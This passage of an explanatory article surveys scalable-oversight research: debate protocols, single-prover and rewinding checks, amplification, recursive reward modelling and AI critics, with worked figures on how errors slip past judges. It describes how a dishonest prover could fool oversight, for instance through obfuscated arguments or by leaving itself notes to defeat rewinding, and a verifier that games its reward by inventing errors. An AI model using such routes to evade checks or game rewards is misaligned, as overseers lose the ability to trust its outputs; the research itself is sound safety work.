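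The proof shows that good forecasts of a manageable size exist for Bob, but it constructs them by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers. Obtaining those answers would take an exponential amount of computing, so training would have to find the forecasts in some other way.

### When an honest Alice loses

Now suppose that all 100 sub-claims are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob can make the same forecast as before. Alice can pick any sub-claim and show that he should have said 100% instead of 99%, but this earns her almost nothing, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

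The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every small probability ε, changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each sub-claim is enough to overturn the conclusion for certain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. Even with the errors spread as thinly as possible, each favourable study would need a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4. To deny the claim, Bob has to misjudge at least some of the studies by a lot, and Alice can penalise him for it.

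An earlier preprint defined stability differently, through conditional probabilities, and this led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists all three as authors.

Stability matters only for completeness. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can beat her whether she is right or wrong. This casts doubt on how far the protocol solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano worried that a judge can't tell an honest argument with 100 essential steps from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate doesn't distinguish them either, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and it rejects both.

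They answer that Alice needs only one stable argument for her conclusion, however many unstable ones there are, and that training will reward her for finding it. This is plausible where evidence is plentiful. A programmer whose reviewer doesn't trust any single test can add more, until a serious bug could stay hidden only if many tests were misleading. It is much less plausible for an ordinary mathematical proof, where one false line can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate the fuzzier ones. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems divide neatly into these two kinds.

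### Right on average

Even with stable arguments, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. Under the theorem's conditions, a fully trained Alice answers questions from a given distribution correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. If ε is 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time, but the theorem gives no way to tell which answers are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't prove that the judge can always tell which debater is correct. Someone who asks whether a particular contract is acceptable therefore learns only that the answer came from a system that is usually right about such contracts.

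The conditions are also demanding. With ρ = 4, five levels of sub-claims and ε = 1%, Alice must have stable arguments on all but about one question in 410,000. She must also know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up, again on all but about one question in 410,000. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that these conditions hold for questions that people can't check.

The theorem is also weaker than the 2018 one because it describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. If Alice has to show her hand first in rock-paper-scissors, Bob can always win, but his winning move depends on hers. Similarly, the theorem guarantees Bob a good reply to each of Alice's strategies, but the reply may differ from one strategy to the next. He has to keep up with her as she changes during training, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend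 updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It protects the judge on every question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her conclusion must follow from these answers by a rule that everyone accepted at the start. Bob then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on its importance, and Alice has to split that one. At the lowest level, the human judge answers the sub-claim Bob has reached, and Alice wins if her answer matches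 the judge's.

The measure that Bob uses is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims with the property that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Give each sub-claim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights:

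ρ = min (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t_q*)

This is the same quantity as the ρ in the definition of stability. Bob uses the weights to choose which sub-claim to check, picking each with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. Suppose Alice's conclusion is wrong. The sub-claims she answered wrongly then form a sensitive block, since correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has at least 1 of the total weight of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of her wrong answers, without needing to know which ones are wrong.

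In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent that does social science research writes a paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The parties have agreed that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If he picks one at random, his chance of finding a false claim is at least 17/66, or about 26%. Li and colleagues use fractions instead of whole papers. If Alice claims two thirds of the papers when there is no majority, her claims must be false for at least a sixth of all papers. Bob's chance of finding a false claim is then at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4, and the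 sensitivity is 4.

The following table shows what happens when Alice claims a larger or smaller majority.

| Papers that Alice counts in favour, out of 99 | False ones it takes to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

With a limit of 4, Alice loses immediately if she says that 50 or 55 papers support the assumption, even if she is telling the truth. The contract exceeds the limit by even more. Its sensitivity is 300, because one bad clause is enough to make it fail. Li and colleagues think the restriction is natural, because we should be suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if a single one of them were wrong.

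### What five levels cost

The claim Bob picks usually needs further debate. If he picks one of the 66 papers, Alice has to split the claim that this paper is correct and supports the assumption into smaller claims, and her new argument must also have a sensitivity of at most 4. At each level, if the claim being debated is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false claim from the new argument. His chance of doing so at all five levels is at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

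A single run might therefore accept a wrong answer 99.9% of the time. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer the first time she loses. The judge needs about 3,100 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. Each run ends with one question to a person, so at a minute per question, checking one answer takes about 51 hours of human judgment.

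This is a lot of work, but far less than checking everything. If every claim splits into 99 others, five levels produce 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom. At a minute each, checking them would take one person about 18,000 years without a break. But the savings shrink as the sensitivity limit rises. If the judge wanted to admit arguments with a sensitivity of 50, so that Alice could defend a majority of one, the judge would need more than 900 million runs for a 95% chance of catching her.

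Li and colleagues call their guarantee worst-case because it applies to each wrong claim separately, whatever strategy Alice uses to defend it. This is full soundness, which prover-estimator debate doesn't provide. Completeness still depends on Alice, who has to find an argument that stays within the limit at every level and know the right answer to every sub-claim in it.

The theorem also takes as given the rule for combining the answers to the sub-claims. Li and colleagues require a rule that always gives the right answer when those answers are right, and they assume that people can easily verify that it does. But suppose the 99 papers all studied university students, and the agent's data are about pensioners. A majority of the papers might then be a poor test of the assumption, even if Alice counts honestly. In the social sciences, choosing the rule may be the hardest part of the review.

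### Why better rules can't lower the cost much

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with far fewer than 3,100 questions if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions.

Li and colleagues strengthen their result by giving the checking side every advantage. Bob is honest and works with the judge, and both can see the entire tree of sub-claims from the start. They may ask *m* questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose one set of human answers makes the conclusion true, and the sensitivity at every point in the tree is at least ρ. Li and colleagues show that there is always a second set that makes the conclusion false and differs from the first mostly where Bob and the judge are unlikely to look. In a tree with *d* levels, switching from the first set to the second changes the chance that they approve the conclusion by at most *m*/ρᵈ.

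With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, Bob and the judge need at least 922 questions to be right 95% of the time in both situations. A better protocol could therefore cut the 3,100 questions by at most about two thirds. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, because a judge who sees the same question twice can reuse the answer.

Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this result, even though its judge asks only one question, because Li and colleagues also count Bob's questions. Bob may have to work out what a person would say at every step before he knows which step to dispute.

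The bound would not apply to a protocol that could exploit the way human judgment works. Some of the most powerful results about interactive proofs exploit the details of a computation in this way. One of them, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak verifier can check any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, without an opponent. Its proof needs an explicit description of the computation. Using the same method here would require reading the code of human judgment, as Li and colleagues put it, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment might help.

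### Doing without the opponent

In sensitivity-limited debate, Bob never has to decide whether a paper is good. For a majority vote, a short program could compute the weights and pick a paper at random. This raises the question of whether the judge needs a second AI system.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose protocols that use only one prover, because they doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate requires two models of equal ability, incentives that make them argue properly, and at least one model that tells the truth.

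Their main results require robustness instead of stability. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the instructions call for 10,000 human judgments, and the result is robust to changes in 10% of them. In the simplest version, no question depends on the answer to an earlier one, and the protocol works as follows.

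Alice follows the instructions and keeps a record of every question and answer. A computer program acts for the judge and calls on a person only when a judgment is needed. Alice and the program exchange mathematical messages in which she tries to prove that the recorded answers lead to her result. At the end, the program requests a small selection of entries. A person answers the same questions, and the program rejects Alice's result if any answer differs from the record. Alice also has to prove that these are the questions the instructions call for, so that she can't substitute easier ones.

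This kind of proof is very fast to check because the program reads only a small part of the record, but that also means it can miss a few false answers. Robustness makes up for this. If Alice's result is wrong, she would have to falsify more than 1,000 of the 10,000 answers to support it, and 29 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed depends on the share of answers that must be false, and hardly at all on the length of the record. Without robustness, a single false answer might be enough to support a wrong result, and the program would have to check 9,500 answers for the same chance of finding it.

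The protocol becomes more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because an early false answer can change what the right questions are. In that case, Alice has to send checksums, short numerical summaries of her record, before the checking starts, so that she can't adjust the record as she goes along. The number of human judgments grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages.

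Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could become robust if we rephrased questions or asked several people and took the majority answer. This helps some tasks more than others. Suppose five lawyers read each of the 300 clauses, and a clause passes if at least three of them accept it. Alice can now hide one bad clause by falsifying three of the 1,500 answers. Catching her 95% of the time would take about 950 random checks, more than three times the 300 readings one lawyer needs to review the whole contract.

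This difficulty has a general cause. Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have shown that no efficient proof of this kcan work for all computations that consult an oracle. For example, a computation might ask 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so the judge would have to check them all. The majority of one has the same problem, although a different theorem covers it.

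Chen and colleagues' protocol doesn't need robustness if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if Alice submits the wrong one, a single question at a random point will very probably expose her. The protocol also relies on cryptography, and protects only against provers with limited computing power. It could be useful for checking answers that a model has drawn from a large database, because a standard method turns any database into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to turn human judgment into one.

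All of these protocols also need exact instructions before Alice starts. Li and colleagues note that their own protocol is more flexible because Alice can decide how to split a claim when she gets to it. It may be impossible to say in advance which questions a good reviewer would ask about a 200-page research report.

### Rewinding the prover

Barnes and colleagues' debate rules let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to make single-prover proofs more efficient. Whoever controls the computer running a model can save the model's state and restore it later, which erases the model's memory of what happened in between.

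In their protocol, Alice prepares her record but doesn't send it. The judge's program saves her state at that moment and asks for one entry, then restores the saved state before asking for each new entry. Alice never knows what else the program has asked, so she can't adapt her story to the questions.

For robust computations, a single run accepts a wrong result with a probability of at most one third, however much computing power Alice has. Five runs reduce this to less than half a percent. The protocol needs no cryptography, and it requires less of the judge's program than earlier single-prover protocols, apart from preparation that the program does once for each computation.

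The guarantee fails if Alice has any storage that the program doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to an outside file or send a message could leave itself a note about the questions so far. The protocol therefore depends on tight control over everything the model can access.

Guan and colleagues tested it on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a classifier of the same design as the judge in that experiment, which recognises 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Their computation runs this classifier on many different sets of six pixels from one image to check whether the digit is, for example, a 5. It outputs yes if the classifier's answer is yes for more than half of the sets.

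The largest version involved about 67 million answers from the classifier. The judge's program typically checked 80 of them, and its chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion. Compared with running the computation directly, the judge's program took about an eighth of the time and the prover took about 60 times as long.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They selected 50 images for which the majority was clear enough to make the computation robust. The program could have estimated a simple majority vote without a prover by collecting about as many answers itself. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state each time.

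The protocol verifies which digit the classifier assigns to most six-pixel views of an image, and that digit can be wrong. The experiment used only images for which the majority label was correct, so a verified result was also a correct one. Suppose it had included a 4 that the classifier labels as a 9 in most views. The claim that most views are labeled 9 would be true, so an honest prover could get it accepted every time, and no amount of extra checking would reveal that the digit is a 4.

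## How do errors pass through amplification?

In amplification, a person combines a model's answers to smaller questions into one answer, and the model then learns from that answer, including any mistakes in it. Unlike in debate, no opposing system looks for the answer's weak point.

### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses a city's choice between two public transit designs to explain why ordinary training falls short. People may judge transit plans badly, and a model trained to imitate their judgment will inherit its faults. The model could instead be trained on how past systems turned out, but each new result takes ten years.

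With amplification, a person splits the question of which design to choose into smaller questions about how useful each design would be, what it would cost, and what could go wrong. The current model answers these, and the person weighs the answers and picks a design. The model then trains on the original question and the person's final answer, so that it learns to give such answers without the smaller questions.

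At the start, the model answers at random and can't help people, so it learns to answer only the questions they can answer alone. Once it can answer those, people can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it learns next. To save people's time, a second model learns to split questions and combine answers as they do, and takes over most of that work.

In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the person's way of splitting questions and combining the results, and nobody compares the answer with the truth.

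### A tree of people

Barnes told Filan that each round builds on the one before. The first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The second imitates a person who can hand small tasks to the first model, so it imitates a tree of people two levels deep. Each further round adds a level.

The ideal limit of this process is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of copies of herself, who can all ask further copies, and so on, which is why the name contains itself. If everyone asks ten questions, the sixth level below the top has a million people.

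Such a tree can give a wrong answer even if everyone in it is trying to give a good one, which is the reason for trusting it. Well-meaning people make mistakes, and these are all copies of the same person. If she doesn't know that tunnelling can make nearby buildings sink, none of the million copies will think to ask about it, unless one comes across it while looking into something else. So even the ideal limit doesn't guarantee a right answer, and a trained model only approximates that limit.

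### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, a table lists where each number from 1 to 64 moves within that range, and the model has to say where a number ends up after as many as 63 moves. To find where 5 ends up after 12 moves, the system asks where it ends up after six, then where the resulting number ends up after six more. It can look up single moves in the table.

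The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computing per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question or combine the results. A model can therefore progress from single steps to long chains of steps without anyone supplying the answers to the questions that need long chains.

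But a hand-written program took the person's place. It always split the question in a way that worked, and the simplest questions always got the right answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Errors occurred even under these conditions. The model was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was slightly less accurate on longer chains than the model was on chains one level shorter, because it needed several correct answers from the model to produce one correct answer of its own.

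### How small errors add up

If a conclusion needs 100 sub-answers, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The person at the top of the tree may not notice anything unusual. Suppose she asks ten questions, and the model answers each by combining ten sub-answers. If the sub-answers are 99% reliable, the ten answers she sees are each about 90% reliable, so on average about one of them is wrong.

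A conclusion that can survive a few wrong sub-answers is in less danger. For the others, the obvious remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each of three answers is wrong with probability *a*, independently of the other two, the majority is wrong with probability

*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)

For *a* = 10%, this is 2.8%. For *a* = 1%, it is about 0.03%, which raises the chance of getting all 100 sub-answers right from 37% to 97%.

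The gain disappears if the three answers share their errors. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggests having three instances of the same LLM analyse a patient's symptoms separately. If the model has never learned to recognise a rare disease, all three instances will miss it. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and half of these errors come from questions it always gets wrong. A majority of three then lowers the error rate only to 5.8%, and adding more votes can't lower it below 5%. On a question the model gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

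Someone or something also has to count the votes. John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts, noted that voting can't help if the part that takes the vote is too unreliable. For a majority of three, Evans and Schulman (2003) put the limit at one failure in six. At that rate or higher, the result is worse than a single answer, as long as single answers are right more often than not. If single answers are wrong 10% of the time, a failure rate of 8% in the counting is enough to cancel the benefit. A computer can count identical numbers almost perfectly, but if the three answers are paragraphs about a transit plan, deciding whether two of them agree takes judgment.

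### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests where leading models had to write out the whole solution themselves, they usually managed five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

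*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, was used to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt gave the position of the disks, the previous move and a simple rule: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replied with its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt.

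For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers are the same, the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The following table shows how this affects the whole puzzle if the model gets 99.9% of single moves right, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short replies.

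| Required lead in votes | Chance of an error-free solution |
|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

They used a lead of three. They also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because they had noticed that the model's reasoning was often confused when it wrote such replies.

The figures in the table assume that errors are independent, which was nearly true. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. In the full run, though, some moves had more errors than chance would explain, and one took 18 votes to settle. The wrong answers for that move included two versions of the same mistake, in which the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The two versions gave different positions for the disks afterwards, so their votes were counted separately.

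Several features of the puzzle made this error correction possible. The prompt contained the rule, so nobody had to work out how to split the task. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not come up with one. Each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so the model doesn't need to see the rest. Each move also has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can compare votes exactly. The steps have to be small because if each call covered many moves, two replies would rarely match in full. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

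They also knew the right answer for every move, so they measured the model's error rate in advance and used it to choose the model and the required lead. Someone overseeing work that people can't check can't measure the error rate this way, and may not even know whether the model is right more often than wrong on a given step.

In a smaller test, the models also had to work out how to split the problem, which the puzzle had not required. Some copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break up the multiplication of two large numbers, and others voted on the proposals and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has exact answers, though, and there are well-known ways to split it up.

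### Faults that voting on sub-answers can't correct

Real questions can go wrong in more ways than a puzzle with a known solution. The transit example shows four of them.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong leaf answer (an answer at the bottom of the tree) | The model underestimates the cost of a tunnel |
| Bad split | Nobody asks whether people in wheelchairs can reach the platforms |
| Wrong combination | The person compares ten years of costs for one design with thirty for the other |
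| Drifting imitation | The trained model learns that the cheaper design usually wins and neglects everything else |

More votes may correct the estimate for the tunnel, but they can't supply a question that nobody asked.

When a question is split badly, the answer can miss its point even if everyone does their part well. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. People trained it by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at higher levels was other summaries. This was more than 50 times cheaper than having people read every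 book, but it meant that people could approve a summary that misrepresented the book even though it was faithful to its input.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Three copies of the model would probably have agreed, since all would have read the same passage. Wu and colleagues also worry about books in which love or resentment builds through small details. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the book summary can miss the main theme even if every chapter summary is good.

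To test the system, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but on average they scored much lower than those the human readers wrote. Ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than those for any of the individual summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

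The research organisation Ought (2020) studied how well people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and supported the sub-claims with quotes. A second expert added quotes as evidence against the sub-claims. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Several participants judged each step, and the claim passed only if all its steps did.

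Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. With the most favourable setting for turning the judgments into verdicts, 10 true claims and only one false one passed. But Ought chose that setting after seeing the data. With another reasonable setting, 12 true claims and nine false ones passed, which raises the false acceptance rate from 4% to 36%. The participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgments.

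Of the nine false claims, eight passed partly because the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. This is a wrong combination, because the sub-claims don't imply the conclusion. The second expert couldn't point this out, since the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no quote could show that evidence was missing.

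Other mistakes came from the lowest level. In one of Ebert's reviews, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to show that a film was about high-school students. Ebert meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review and didn't fit into a short quote.

Imitation can introduce errors even when people split the question well and combine the answers correctly. In the 2018 experiments, the tasks became harder once the model matched 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the combined system, so any mistakes the model copied from it counted toward the 85%. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the trained model may solve a problem in a completely different way from the person who split it up, perhaps by using rules of thumb. The model also doesn't provide a tree of smaller questions that anyone could inspect.

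Wu and colleagues had a related problem. Their model learned from summaries that earlier versions had written, but in use it worked from its own, which were different. They suspect this mismatch made training at the higher levels harder. The last model they trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

### Questions the model can't answer

Barnes has said that obfuscated arguments have an equivalent in amplification, where a question is split into subquestions, some of which the model doesn't know how to answer. The model answers them anyway, and the person combines the answers. Barnes adds that, without going through the whole tree of questions, we can't always tell it from a good one that leads to the right answer.

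Suppose a person asks the model whether each of the 100 ranges contains a divisor of the 617-digit product of two primes. "No" is the best guess every time, so she wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The mistake lies in her choice of questions, since she could have asked for the remainder test instead. A vote among copies of the model wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every copy would answer "no" to all 100 questions.

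## How do errors pass through recursive reward modelling?

A mistake can do more damage in recursive reward modelling than in amplification, because it can change how people score later work. The next system is then trained to meet the faulty standard.

### Training assistants for the evaluators

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a task like running a business has no such score. For these tasks, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a reward model, which learns from a sample of human evaluations and can then score far more work than people have time to evaluate.

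This works only if people can judge the samples. For harder tasks, they get help from assistants that they trained on easier ones. One of the paper's examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants for them in the same way.

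With each level, people do a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues hoped for an argument like a mathematical proof by induction: if the first assistant is trustworthy, and each trustworthy assistant leads to a trustworthy successor, then all are trustworthy. The second condition is doubtful. They called it an important open question whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training can dampen them, for example by using groups of assistants.

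The difference matters a lot over many levels. Suppose the first assistant misses 5% of serious flaws, and each new assistant misses everything its predecessor missed, plus 5% of the rest. The tenth assistant then misses about 40%. If each new assistant instead learns to catch half of what its predecessor missed, but still misses 5% of the rest, the share of flaws missed levels off at about 9%. But it can learn this only if something in its training reveals flaws that its predecessor didn't report.

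### How a missed flaw becomes a standard

Suppose developers train an assistant to check papers about medical trials. Nearly everyone in its training examples completed the trial, so it never learned to check who had dropped out. It now helps a reviewer with a paper about a course for people who sleep badly. The trial assigned 100 people to the course and 100 to a waiting list. Forty people left the course because it wasn't helping them. Of the 60 who finished, 45 (75%) slept better, compared with 45 of the 100 on the waiting list.

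The paper compares 75% with 45% and recommends the course. But if none of the 40 who left slept better, only 45 of the 100 people assigned to the course improved, as many as on the waiting list. The assistant correctly tells the reviewer that the percentages are right and the statistical test is suitable, and the reviewer gives the paper a high score.

After many such scores, the reward model predicts high scores for papers that count only the people who finished. It may even score them higher than papers that count everyone, because they tend to report larger effects. A system trained on this reward model learns to leave out the dropouts.

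The developers then use that system as the next assistant, to help people evaluate research programmes with 50 trials each. The new assistant treats leaving out dropouts as normal. If it does object to their omission, the people scoring its advice ask the first assistant whether the objection matters, and the first assistant answers that it doesn't. The objection earns no reward, so the new assistant learns not to raise it. The reviewer now reads a summary of 50 trials and is even less likely to notice that 40 people are missing from one of them.

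Leike and colleagues saw part of this danger and warned that people must split an evaluation into parts that together cover everything, because a system might change any neglected aspect of its work in an undesirable way. They suggested having one assistant propose the split and another point out what it omits. In the sleep trial, this helps only if the second assistant points out that dropouts are missing.

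### When is checking easier than doing?

Recursive reward modelling depends on the premise that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take an enormous amount of computing, but checking a proposed one is quick.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" acknowledges that its premise, that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, can fail for yes-or-no questions. A bare "yes" is easy to produce, but checking it may require solving the whole problem. The paper argues that the premise holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to write. Obfuscated arguments are an exception to this, because their errors are hard to locate.

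In the round-trip problem, nobody knows a quick way to check, in general, a claim that a network has *no* such trip. "This paper has no serious flaws" is a similar claim. If an assistant objects that 40 people are missing, the reviewer can count them in a minute, but a report of no problems gives the reviewer no particular point to check. Evaluation can therefore be very hard when the assistant finds no flaw, which is when false acceptances happen.

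Some questions also don't get easier when people split them up. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of how to solve climate change. Evaluating an answer may require solving complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise what a text says about a given topic and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques written by the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques, so even with help they missed more than half of these flaws.

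The researchers also compared how well a model could write an answer, recognise a flawed one and explain the flaw. They took the average quality of the model's answers as a baseline. To test recognition, they had the model write two answers and choose the one it rated less likely to be flawed. To test explanation, they had it criticise both answers, and people judged which answer had the less serious valid criticism.

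With summaries, the model's own choices were better than choices based on its criticisms, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The model could apparently detect a poor summary without being able to explain the problem to a person. The same gap appeared in a logic puzzle, but for addition problems and reading comprehension, the criticisms led to better choices. Saunders and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation for such gaps: a model might recognise a careless writer's style without detecting any particular flaw. Either way, a reviewer who relies on written critiques doesn't benefit from information the model fails to include in them.

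*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested GPT-4-based critics on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention. The critics caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. But the critics also invented bugs much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and also invented more. Contractors who edited a critic's review caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented ones.

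McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique and checked the answer, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that unaided reviewers had approved many faulty answers. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and in some of these an invented problem may have misled the reviewer.

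They described their work as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and said they didn't know whether critiques could support further steps. They also warned that critics might introduce new, consistent biases into human ratings, which could make the trained model worse.

Newer models overtook the ones in both studies long ago, so little can be inferred about today's critics from these catch rates. Recognising bad answers has remained a separate difficulty, though. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics became more helpful during training while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged behind, which could make the training collapse. The remedy was to add a first stage that rewards critics directly for correct verdicts.

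### A critic for the critic

A critic can also give the right verdict for a false reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They encountered it at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek while training a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They had found that existing models often accepted wrong proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. For these models, checking a proof was not reliably easier than writing one.

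They therefore trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fundamentally flawed, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its prediction was to their score. But the reward did not depend on whether the listed problems were real, so the verifier could give a bad proof the right score, invent an error to justify it and still earn the full reward.

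The solution was to add a second critic, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier reports are real and justify its score. Mathematicians supplied the training data here too, by scoring a set of reviews. The verifier was then trained on both the accuracy of its scores and the meta-verifier's ratings of its reviews. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though only by the meta-verifier's own rating. The second critic made the reasons for the verdicts more credible, but the verifier's scores were no more accurate than before.

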